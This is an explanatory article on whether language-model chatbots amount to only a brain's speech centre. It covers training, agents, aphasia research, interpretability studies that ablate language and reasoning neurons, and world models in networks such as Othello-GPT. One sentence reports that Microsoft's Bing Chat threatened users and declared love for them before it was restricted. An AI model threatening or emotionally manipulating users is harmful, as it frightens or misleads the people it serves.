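# Are language-model chatbots only the speech centre of an intelligence? World models, grounding, planning, memory and agency

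## What the speech-centre claim says

The speech-centre comparison describes the limits of large language models by likening them to one part of the human brain. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. It produces the words in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who make the comparison grant that these systems handle language very well, but argue that language areas without the rest of the brain would lack most of what makes up intelligence: senses, lasting memory, plans, purposes, and any picture of the world that the words are about.

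In *An Abomination Worth Understanding*, Viktor Toth, who has a long career in computing and science, likens a language model to "one part of a human brain (its speech center), frozen in time" and cut off from the other parts. He calls it frozen because its training is over and it carries nothing from one conversation into the next. He adds that it has no agency, sense of self or sensory input. Toth is less dismissive than this suggests, since he also describes the model as superhuman intelligence and the human brain as an engine for "weighted matrix math". The starkest lines on his page, about speech cut out of the brain that would give it meaning, come from an essay that ChatGPT wrote at his request.

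In a comment that Soundwave (2024) quoted on a video-game forum, a user named sc94597 compares language models to Wernicke's area, a region of the temporal lobe that neurologists have long associated with understanding speech. The user also calls vision models "really complex eyes", like those of a mantis shrimp, which do a lot of processing and not much else. In *Language Savants*, Tom Gruber (2023), a co-founder of the company that created Apple's assistant Siri, describes chatbots that pass a law exam without studying and have no idea which of their statements are true. The journalist Benj Edwards, in a line that Willison (2025) reposted, writes of "intelligence without agency" and of a voice that belongs to no one.

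Neuroscientists have made versions of the comparison too. "They're language processors," Nancy Kanwisher of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the science writer George Musser, and nobody should expect them to think. Musser's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* (2024) explains that a stroke in a language area can leave a person unable to speak but still able to add, play chess or compose a symphony. If people can think without being able to speak, a machine's mastery of speech is poor evidence that it thinks. In Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025), Kanwisher's colleague Ev Fedorenko likens the brain's language network to "early LLMs" (large language models), which have changed a good deal since.

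### The lobotomy image

The comparison is also called the "labotomised speech centre", a misspelling of "lobotomised" of unknown origin. A lobotomy, or leucotomy, was an operation for severe mental illness that the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced in 1935 with the neurosurgeon Almeida Lima. They damaged the prefrontal white matter, the fibres that link the front of the brain to the rest, through small holes in the skull. According to *From lobotomy to connectomics* (González, Rumià and colleagues, 2026), this partly disconnected the frontal cortex from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and from the limbic structures involved in emotion and motivation. Some patients grew less anxious and agitated, while others became apathetic, changed in personality, or developed abulia, a loss of the will to begin anything.

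Damage to the frontal lobes can leave a person's separate abilities intact but no longer organised by a plan. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria drew that conclusion from his patients, and *Disorganized behavior on Link's cube test* describes one of his favourite tasks for showing it. The patient has to build one large cube from 27 small ones so that only painted faces show. A sensible person starts by checking how many painted faces each cube has, but frontal patients often just start building. Ordinary tests can also miss the damage. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* recounts the case of an architect with frontal damage who scored average or better on a wide range of tests, yet could no longer produce a design and had to retire. A critic of chatbots might understandably draw the comparison, since chatbots do well in exams and produce fluent speech but, in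 the critic's view, have nothing directing those abilities.

Taken literally, though, the phrase combines two different injuries. A lobotomised patient still sees, hears, remembers and knows what a chair is, and loses mainly drive and foresight. An isolated speech centre would have lost perception, memory and knowledge as well. Evidence that a language model plans badly would therefore fit either image, while evidence that it has no knowledge of the world would fit only the isolated speech centre.

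"Lobotomised" has a second, largely unrelated meaning among chatbot users, who apply it to a chatbot that its owner has made duller or more cautious, usually, they suspect, through safety training. Ars Technica's *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy* (2023) reported such a case after Microsoft restricted a chatbot that had been threatening users and declaring its love for them. A user quoted in 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* said the same of a replacement model on the companion app Character.AI. *Family influence and psychiatric care* reproduces a similar remark from the old surgical literature, that every patient probably loses "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality".

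Safety training is not always the cause, either. Microsoft's changes to Bing included caps of 50 messages a day and five per conversation. When users complained in spring 2026 that Claude had been "nerfed" (weakened), its developer, Anthropic, said it had adjusted the default level of reasoning, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). These complaints are about something a product stopped doing, whereas the speech-centre comparison is about abilities that critics say language models never had.

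### Four claims in one comparison

Someone who accepts the comparison usually accepts four things at once:

1. A language model does what the brain's language areas do.
2. It lacks world models (internal representations of how things stand in some domain and how they change), grounding (a connection between words and the things they are about), planning, memory and agency.
3. More training of the same kind cannot supply what is missing.
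4. It is therefore narrow AI.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A network might do everything the language areas do and also some of what other parts of a human brain do. It might lack memory and plans without working anything like human language areas. And an ability that is missing this year can appear next year after a larger training run. The list of missing parts would then have been right when it was written, but the prediction about training would have been wrong.

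The people who use the comparison split along these lines. Gruber thinks chatbots have no notion of truth, but he also says that more computing power and data make the models more capable "with no end in sight", so he is not among those who think training has hit a wall. Ben Goertzel, of the AI company SingularityNET, denies that language models are close to human-level general intelligence, but allows in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that they could form significant parts of a system that is.

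The firmest defenders of the claim about training are the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. They wrote *AI and the limits of language* in 2022, after a Google engineer had declared the company's chatbot LaMDA a person. They argue that much of what people know, and nearly all of what animals know, has never been in words or symbols, so a system that learns from text will miss it no matter how much text it is given. They conclude, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*, that such systems would fall short "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe".

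LeCun, who announced his departure from Meta in November 2025 to pursue a different design, still defends the position. In a public debate covered by The Decoder, he argued that predicting tokens cannot capture the continuous physical world. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, replied that scaling up current language models can keep producing more capable systems. The two could agree on every current test result and still disagree about this. How strong the claim is depends on what "of the same kind" means. The claim is fairly modest if the phrase means more text, and few developers now rely on text alone, but it is much bolder if the phrase also covers training on images, tool use and the outcomes of the model's own attempts.

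Narrow AI is a system, such as a chess program, that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. Its usual opposite is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions of AGI vary. Musser describes it as a system with "humanlike adaptability and creativity". Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* requires abilities not tied to a particular problem and a result essentially indistinguishable from human intelligence. The Register (2023) treats AGI as another name for "strong AI", meaning a system that gets its results by thinking rather than merely getting them. That last definition concerns the process inside the machine, so accomplishments alone could not satisfy it.

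Here, AGI means a system that matches a well-educated adult across the whole range of cognitive abilities, a standard that researchers have tried to turn into scorecards. A system can fall short of this without being narrow. A chatbot that translates Latin, drafts a contract and debugs a program, but forgets the user by the next morning, is more general than a chess program but does not match an educated adult. So the "therefore" in the fourth claim is not justified on its own. Missing faculties may well make a system less general, but how much less depends on what it can still do without them.

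### How developers train and run a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and have it predict each token from the ones before. The critic Dan McQuillan, quoted in jpluimers (2025), *danmcquillan (@danmcquillan@kolektiva.social) on Twitter*, gives a standard example: "The cat sat on the", followed by a blank. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give "mat" 0.60, "floor" 0.10 and "sofa" 0.05 (invented figures), with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

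The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "mat", the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.5. If it continues with "sofa", the penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The program shifts each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats the process. To write text, software picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text.

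McQuillan calls this a computational guessing game, which is a fair description of the task but doesn't explain how the network comes to guess well. After "17 + 26 =", the best guess is "43". A network could produce that answer by memorising the sum or by learning a procedure for addition, and the penalty would be the same in both cases. Most of the dispute over what language models lack is about what training has built inside them to keep that penalty low, and the definition of the task cannot settle it.

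After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they use the same prediction task on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as sample conversations between a user and a helpful assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of imitating text that somebody wrote. A scoring procedure rates the answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated ones more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, on an international assessment by AI researchers, reports that progress comes increasingly from this later training, and that the resulting systems still fail at some simple tasks, such as counting objects.

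The weights stay fixed once training ends, which is what "frozen in time" literally means. Anything else the model takes into account has to fit in its context window, the text available to it at one time. During a conversation, the software supplies the earlier messages again at each turn, which is how a model with fixed weights can answer a question about something the user wrote ten minutes ago.

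Two additions have changed how models run. One is step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes intermediate text, often at length, before the visible answer and can use it to try an approach, check it and drop it. LeCun has objected, in an interview excerpted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, that a language model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token and is therefore purely reactive, like the fast, intuitive "System 1" in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of thinking. Computation per token is fixed in the standard design, but a model that writes five thousand tokens before answering does far more computation than one that answers at once, so the limit does not apply to the answer as a whole. This does not settle whether the extra text amounts to planning.

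The other addition is tools. Developers train the model to write requests, such as a search query or a line of code to run, in a set format. Ordinary software recognises the request, carries it out and pastes the result into the context window, and the model continues from there.

### Model, chatbot and agent

In these arguments, "AI" can mean a model, a chatbot or an agent. The model is the trained network by itself, which takes in text and outputs probabilities. A chatbot is a model trained and packaged to hold a conversation. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, uses a tool, gets the result and chooses again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools and manages the context. If asked to repair a program, a chatbot without tools can suggest a correction, while an agent can open the files, change a line, run the tests, read the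 error message and try something else.

The distinction between a language model and the chatbot built from it also affects what counts as evidence. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many different characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user talks to something like a character in a story, and the network is closer to the story's author. If that is right, the essay in which ChatGPT tells Toth's readers that it does not think or remember is a speech by the character rather than a report on the network's workings, though it may still be accurate.

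Much of the disagreement about missing parts comes from people talking about different members of this trio. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* says that ChatGPT simply stops when a conversation ends, and that with no input it has more in common with a brick than with a brain. That is true of the network, but an agent's harness can restart the network every hour with the notes it saved last time, so whether the statement is true of an agent depends on its setup. Similarly, "it has no memory" is true of the network in the sense that its weights do not change after a conversation, but a chatbot may keep a file about its user. Whether "it has no senses" is true also depends on the system, since many current chatbots accept photographs.

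Critics can reply that a notebook and a timer don't amount to a memory and a will, and that a speech centre with added equipment is still a speech centre. Defenders can answer that nobody judges a brain by one region either. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten grants that language models have intrinsic limits but says that "current AIs are no longer LLMs". If that is right, the critics are correct about a kind of system that is no longer the one in use. Whether a given ability belongs to the trained network or to the software around it matters more than the name, and experiments can test this by switching off the tools or examining the network's internal activity while it works.

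## Comparison with the brain's language areas

The first of the four claims is that a language model does what the brain's language areas do. This claim counts against chatbots only if those areas do something separate from thinking, so this section starts with the evidence from humans.

### Language and thought in the human brain

The language network is a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually in the left half of the brain. It is active when a person listens, reads or speaks, and it handles both word meanings and grammar. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence that the network does little besides process language.

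Part of that evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity while a person does a task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes the usual way of finding the network. Researchers show a volunteer sentences and lists of made-up words, then look for areas that respond more to the sentences. This excludes visual areas, which respond equally to both. The volunteer then does a different task in the scanner, and the researchers check whether the same areas respond. According to Mahowald and colleagues, these areas do not respond when people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code, listen to music or work out what somebody else believes.

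A scan can show that a brain area is quiet during a sum, but the effects of a stroke test more directly whether the sum depends on that area. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all ability to produce or understand language, yet some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) describes a 2005 study by Rosemary Varley and colleagues of patients who had largely lost their grammar but could still do arithmetic with one operation nested inside another, as in (2 + 3) × 4. Nesting is also characteristic of sentence structure, so one might have expected the patients to lose both abilities together.

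*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, a 2024 Nature article by Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, argues that people use language to pass on thoughts that other parts of the brain have produced. It grants that language transformed human culture by letting people hand down what they know, but denies that complex thought requires language.

### Formal and functional competence

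Mahowald and colleagues, who include Fedorenko and Kanwisher, apply this division to machines. Formal linguistic competence means getting the form of language right. English speakers know that "blick" could be a word but "bnick" could not. They say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", with "are", even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. They accept "a beautiful five days in New York" but reject "a days". Functional linguistic competence means using language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation as it develops, and understanding other people. In the human brain, the language network supplies formal competence, while functional competence depends heavily on other systems.

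People who conflate language and thought tend to commit one of two fallacies. The first is to assume that anything good at language must be good at thought. Users made this mistake with Eliza, a very simple conversation program of the 1960s, and Mahowald and colleagues think that fluent chatbots encourage it. The second is to assume that anything bad at thought must be bad at language. For example, a critic might see a model make a mistake about the world and conclude that it can reveal nothing about human grammar. The two fallacies are logically equivalent because each is the contrapositive of the other.

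The speech-centre comparison avoids both fallacies, but it can encourage a third, the assumption that a system trained on language can have learned only language. Mahowald and colleagues point out that models can pick up non-linguistic abilities from text because people put much of their reasoning and knowledge into words. In April 2024 they judged that models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence, which developers were trying to improve with specialised training and added tools. The following year, Hanna and colleagues reported that later training had markedly improved models' reasoning, though they still saw a clear gap between formal and functional competence.

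### Riley's argument

The writer Benjamin Riley used the neuroscience to criticise AI companies in a November 2025 essay in The Verge. He argued that people can think without language and that language models are models of language, so there is no reason to expect that making them bigger will produce intelligence. He added that a person who loses language can still reason, hold beliefs and fall in love, but taking language away from a language model would leave nothing.

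Whether this is true depends on what "language" means. If it means text, Riley is plainly right about a text-only model, which has learned everything from text and has no other input or output. But the human equivalent of removing text would be removing every sense from birth, which no aphasia patient has suffered. A stroke destroys the language machinery of an adult who has already learned to count and play chess. The matching experiment on a model would train it as usual, then disable whatever handles grammar and test whether it can still add. Researchers could do this if they can find the parts that handle grammar.

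### How researchers find and disable parts of a model

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each token. MLPs are made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron's activation is a number that depends on the input, and researchers can record it or change it to see how this affects the answer. A circuit is the small part of a model that carries out a given task.

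In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain-imaging research to look for language units in language models. They gave the models sentences and lists of non-words, and picked out the units whose activations differed most between the two. When they set those units to zero, the models did worse on language tasks. The chosen units also predicted recordings from human brains better than random units did. They looked for reasoning units in the same way, with mixed results.

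Hanna and colleagues doubt that this shows a language network. Zero is an unusual value for many units, so setting them to zero can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to their normal function. Some units also have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activation will tend to pick out these units, and even recording their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have disabled some generally important units along with, or instead of, any language units.

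Later studies compare pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", while "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". In a method called attribution patching, researchers run both through the model and give each neuron a score:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would shift the model's preference for the right verb. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.3. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3, or 0.45. A neuron that responds just as strongly to the plural but doesn't affect the verb choice scores zero.

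These scores are estimates, so researchers check them by ablation: they disable the neurons and measure how much worse the model performs. They can set a neuron to zero or give it the activation it would have had on the alternative input. The second method makes the neuron carry misleading information, but with a value the model might normally produce.

### Separate circuits for language and reasoning

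Hanna and colleagues applied a related method to the links between components. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (weights) that had only been pretrained. Five tasks tested formal competence, including subject-verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. Another five tested functional competence, with questions such as which box holds the apple or what the capital of France is. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuits were small, with subject-verb agreement needing 0.71% of the links on average and a question about the colours of objects needing 3%.

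Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between models' circuits for different grammatical tasks, whereas a language network like the brain's should make these circuits largely coincide. They measured overlap by dividing the number of links that two circuits share by the number that belong to either. The median was 0.15 for two formal tasks and 0.11 for a formal and a functional one, a very small difference. Much of the overlap came from a set of MLPs, spread across all the layers, that every circuit used.

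A second measure gave a different result. Hanna and colleagues ran one task through the circuit for another, feeding misleading activations to everything outside that circuit, and measured how much of the model's normal performance survived, from zero (none) to one (all). The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 for the two ways of crossing between the groups. Circuits therefore did badly on other tasks even within their own group. But when the researchers sorted tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks clustered together, separate from the functional ones. The separation was even clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with single neurons.

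Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), including Fedorenko, ran a larger test in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. Neuroscientists do not treat human reasoning as a single system, so the team divided it into three domains: formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning (such as whether a rubber duck floats) and social reasoning (such as how Ali feels after losing a competition). "Formal" here is unrelated to formal linguistic competence. They added language as a fourth domain and tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in total. The models did about equally well in all four domains, with averages between 81% and 85%.

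For each task, the team listed the top 0.1% of MLP neurons by attribution score. Lists for tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and lists for tasks in different domains by 3.0%. This is equivalent to two lists of 1,000 neurons sharing about 229 in the first case and 58 in the second. Two random lists would share only one or two, so the domains are distinct but not fully separate. A program that sorted the tasks by overlap alone came close to reproducing the four domains.

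They then disabled the top neurons for one task while the model did another, and repeated this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. The language neurons were the most specialised. Disabling them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on the reasoning tasks.

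| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

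The overall figure of 25.9 points is somewhat inflated because formal reasoning, which shows the largest losses, has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points. The result for social reasoning is in the same direction as the others but is not statistically significant. Han and colleagues assigned many tasks to a domain by judgement, since nobody has yet tested those tasks in a brain scanner.

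Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons merely respond to subject matter. Physical problems mention lamps and liquids, while social problems mention people and feelings, so a network could tell them apart without reasoning about either. The researchers grouped the tasks by similarity of wording and meaning, using four standard measures, and none reproduced the domains nearly as well as the neurons did. The domain effect also remained when they controlled for each measure, though it was much weaker after they controlled for the meanings of whole sentences.

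They also ran GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. It did well on the language tasks and failed the reasoning tasks, usually by giving the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its neurons broadly separated language from everything else but did not properly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The GPT-2 sample texts that Mahowald and colleagues print are grammatical but make limited sense. Of all the models in these studies, GPT-2 best fits the description of a speech centre without the rest of a brain, and Fedorenko's own comparison was with "early" language models.

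### Why the two studies disagree about a unified language network

Han and colleagues don't explain why they found more unity among language tasks than Hanna and colleagues did, but differences in method probably account for some of the gap. Hanna's circuits had to recover most of a model's performance, so they included many components that matter a little to many tasks. Han's lists contain only the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues extended their lists to the top 5%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, a ratio of 1.4. Hanna's medians of 0.15 and 0.11 give almost the same ratio. The match may be partly luck, because Han counted neurons and Hanna counted links, but it suggests that models have small groups of specialised components within a much larger set of shared ones.

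The choice of tasks also affects the overlap, because near-duplicate tasks are bound to raise it within a domain. Three of Han's eight language tasks test agreement between words like "this" or "these" and a noun, and many of the arithmetic tasks come in two versions, one in digits and one in words. In Hanna's study, the highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. Hanna's five formal tasks had less in common with one another.

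Size and training may also contribute to the difference, since Han's models were much larger and had been fine-tuned. They can't be the whole explanation, because Hanna's smaller models did well on most of their tasks. The two studies agree in their causal tests, where components that serve one language task do more for other language tasks than for reasoning.

Kisako and colleagues compared language with arithmetic in five models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters, a narrower question that let them control the wording more tightly. The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, although the two share no symbols. When the researchers told the models to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it, the models used a different circuit. The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt.

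The hardest test of separation used two tasks that depend on the structure of an expression. In one, the model had to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it had to find a particular word in a short sentence, which required working out how the words group together. Neither task's circuit could do the other task. In their main experiments, Kisako and colleagues looked only at the first token of each answer, and all their prompts were in English. They also warn that low overlap does not prove independence, because a few shared links may contribute much of the computation.

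### What the ablations mean for Riley's argument

If Riley's thought experiment is read as describing something like a stroke, these results contradict it. With the most important language neurons disabled, Han's models reasoned almost as well as before. In one demonstration, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. They disabled a larger share of neurons for this, the top 5%, so that the effects would show up in a single answer. With its language neurons disabled, the model made errors of grammar and word form but got the physics right. When its physical-reasoning neurons were disabled instead, it got the physics wrong but still wrote good English.

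They also undermine the inference from "a model of language" to "a model of nothing but language". Han's models had learned to do some of what other networks do in a human brain, using largely different neurons from those they used for grammar. If the language areas handle little besides language, then a model that also has specialised machinery for physical and social problems is not a copy of the language areas alone. The first of the four claims is therefore roughly true of GPT-2 but false of these later models.

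The parallel with aphasia has a limit. A person with global aphasia cannot understand a spoken question, so researchers have to set the problem without words. Han's models received the physical and social problems in words, and they must still have been able to interpret them after the ablation. The way the researchers chose the neurons explains this. A neuron scores highly if it distinguishes "key" from "keys", but not if it is equally necessary for processing both, because its activation is then the same for each. The "language neurons" are therefore the ones that determine such things as agreement, word endings and category names, and the parts of the model needed for comprehension may lie largely elsewhere. Disabling these neurons is more like causing a loss of grammar than global aphasia. In one of the models, the researchers also set the neurons to zero, an intervention that does not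 depend on a contrast within the new task. This too left reasoning almost unharmed, but the researchers had selected those neurons by the same contrast.

Some of the problems relied less on words. Han's tasks included sums in digits, logic in symbols and short computer programs, and disabling the language neurons barely reduced performance on the reasoning tasks as a whole. Hanna and colleagues also tested sums in digits, along with a task of repeating random tokens. The circuits for these two tasks did not contain the circuits for grammar, although both overlapped with them slightly. It is hard to give a text-only model problems that rely much less on words than these.

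Riley can also reply that separate machinery need not work well, and Kisako and colleagues give him some support. They found that the circuit for doing a sum could not reliably identify which part to do first, a step people usually need, and that the circuit for identifying the first part could not reliably do the sum. They suggest that models may work out several parts at once or rely on a collection of rules of thumb. If so, a model could have an arithmetic circuit quite distinct from its grammar and still fail on unfamiliar sums. Most of Han's problems were short, and all were easy enough for the models to get right most of the time, so they are weak evidence of how far the reasoning goes.

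These experiments also don't test the claim about further training. The six large models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers had fine-tuned all of them, so next-token prediction may not fully explain how they are organised. The contrast with GPT-2 shows that a larger model with the same general design can have an ability that GPT-2 lacks, along with neurons dedicated to it, but not that every missing ability will develop this way. The 46 tasks also leave out most of what the critics say is missing. None of them required a model to carry out a plan, remember anything from an earlier conversation or pursue a goal.

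### A comparison with receptive aphasia

In *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* (*Advanced Science*, 2025), Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues looked for a different similarity between brains and models. People with Wernicke's aphasia, a form of receptive aphasia, speak with normal rhythm and grammar but often make no sense, and they have trouble understanding others. Chatbots can also be fluent and wrong, so the researchers investigated whether the two are also alike in their internal processing.

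The researchers used resting brain scans of 234 people with aphasia after a stroke, 15 with a stroke but no aphasia, and 63 with neither. They divided the outer layer of the brain into nine networks and marked each one as active or inactive at each moment, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible patterns. They then fitted a statistical model that assigns each pattern an energy, with low energy for common patterns. The result can be pictured as a landscape where brain activity is a ball that rolls about and tends to settle in the valleys. A simulation showed how long the ball stayed in each valley and how often it moved between them.

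Watanabe and colleagues summarised these figures with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is close to zero if the figures are similar for all valleys or routes, and close to one if a few dominate. In receptive aphasia, the moves between valleys were unusually unequal, and more so in patients with poorer comprehension. In expressive aphasia, which mainly affects the production of speech, the time spent in each valley was unusually equal.

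The researchers then sorted the internal units of four language models into nine clusters and analysed them in the same way. Both kinds of inequality were high in all four models, which placed them near the patients with Wernicke's aphasia and far from the healthy volunteers.

This evidence is thin because the study had only six patients with Wernicke's aphasia, and so small a sample can easily miss a real difference between patients and models. The models were GPT-2, an even smaller Google model called ALBERT, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-3.1, and a Japanese model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers departed from normal use by running ALBERT's activity through the same layer repeatedly for 200,000 steps, and by making Llama-3.1 and the Japanese model keep writing past the point where they would have stopped. The comparison groups were all human, so the study can't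 show whether the pattern is peculiar to language models or common in artificial networks of any kind. Watanabe and colleagues say the causes may differ, since chatbots' false statements probably come in part from inaccurate training material and aphasia comes from brain damage. They also note that people with Wernicke's aphasia speak less coherently than chatbots write.

Even a solid result of this kind would not support the speech-centre comparison. In aphasia, the language system is damaged but much of the person's thinking may be intact. Critics of chatbots describe the opposite case, a working language system without thinking.

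### Whether language does more for human thought

Riley's argument and most of these experiments start from Fedorenko's view of the human brain, which other researchers dispute. Hanna and colleagues mention two criticisms. Elliot Murphy and Oscar Woolnough think the case for it relies too heavily on functional MRI, and Stephanie Forkel and Peter Hagoort question whether formal and functional language use can be separated. There is also some experimental evidence that language and arithmetic interact. Kisako and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Tomoya Nakai and Kazuo Okanoya in which the structure of a sentence affected how people processed an arithmetic expression with a similar structure. Kisako and colleagues found no comparable connection in language models, where language and arithmetic may be more separate than they are in people.

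A more basic objection, which doesn't dispute what aphasia patients can do, is that they developed these abilities before they lost language. An adult who plays chess after a stroke learned the game, and much else, while language still worked. Such cases show that a mature mind can manage without its language network, but not that it would have matured in the same way without language.

Gary Lupyan, Hunter Gentry and Martin Zettersten argue for that larger role in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025). They argue that words give people compact ways to represent abstract things, such as exact numbers, that are otherwise hard to keep in mind. Many generations developed these words, so a child who learns a language acquires ideas that no child would work out alone. They think the same applies to machines, and that a powerful enough learner exposed to enough language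 will end up with a compressed model of the world the language describes.

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild reaches a similar conclusion by examining AI systems. His *Language and Thought: The View from LLMs* (2025) takes up Daniel Dennett's suggestion that a mind with language may be so different from one without it that we should hesitate to call both minds. Rothschild treats recent AI as a test of this, because some systems train on language and others do not. He grants that language models reason imperfectly, but they can draw inferences on a very wide range of subjects. He attributes this ability to the abstractness and efficiency of words, which he thinks make reasoning computationally manageable.

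The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since Fedorenko and her co-authors already accept that language passes down knowledge. They still disagree about whether language only conveys ideas that a mind could have used anyway, or whether having the words changes what the mind can think. Language models are hard to use as evidence on this question. They show how much a learner can get from an enormous amount of text, but a child doesn't read that much, and can handle objects and follow faces long before talking. Rothschild's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what language contains than about how people think.

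What language contains may matter more to the speech-centre comparison than whether language is a separate faculty. Riley's argument requires language to be both a separate faculty and a poor source of intelligence, and aphasia is evidence only that it is separate. If Lupyan and his colleagues are right, a network trained only on text should learn more than rules for arranging words, and researchers who probe its activations should be able to find some record of the situation the words describe.

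## World models inside language models

Researchers have found representations inside language models of the situations that words describe. Whether these amount to a "world model" depends on how the term is defined, and people on opposite sides of the argument often define it differently.

### Two senses of "world model"

In the weaker sense, a network has a world model if its activations encode the current state of some domain and it uses that information to produce its output. In the stronger sense, it must also predict how an action changes that state:

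s′ = f(s, a)

Here s is the present state, a is the action and s′ is the resulting state. For a glass at the edge of a table, the weaker sense requires the network to encode where the glass is, while the stronger sense requires it to predict that the glass will fall if someone pushes it. A system with the stronger kind of world model could compare actions before taking one.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used the weaker sense of "world model" in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They found geographical coordinates and dates inside a language model and called them basic ingredients of a world model, but said these were not a causal model of how things change.

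*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) uses a more demanding idea of a world model. It treats thinking as building models of a situation in order to draw inferences, make predictions and plan. In its proposed design, the language model only translates sentences into a computer program that describes the situation, including what is uncertain about it. Separate software then draws conclusions from the program. For example, given the results of a few tug-of-war matches, the software can estimate who will win the next one. This design is close to a speech centre with a world model attached. LeCun's proposed alternative to language models also relies on a world model in this more demanding sense, and developers also use "world model" for systems trained on video.

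A defender who points to a map inside a model and a critic who points to a failed prediction can therefore both be right, because they are using "world model" in different senses. Each experiment is easier to interpret if we identify which sense it tests.

### Finding a board inside a network

A board game is a small world that researchers can check completely. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can alter several squares, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

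In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a single token, such as "E6", and the network's only task was to predict the next one. Its training included no rules and no description of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

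The network might have memorised the games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised sequences cannot explain its success.

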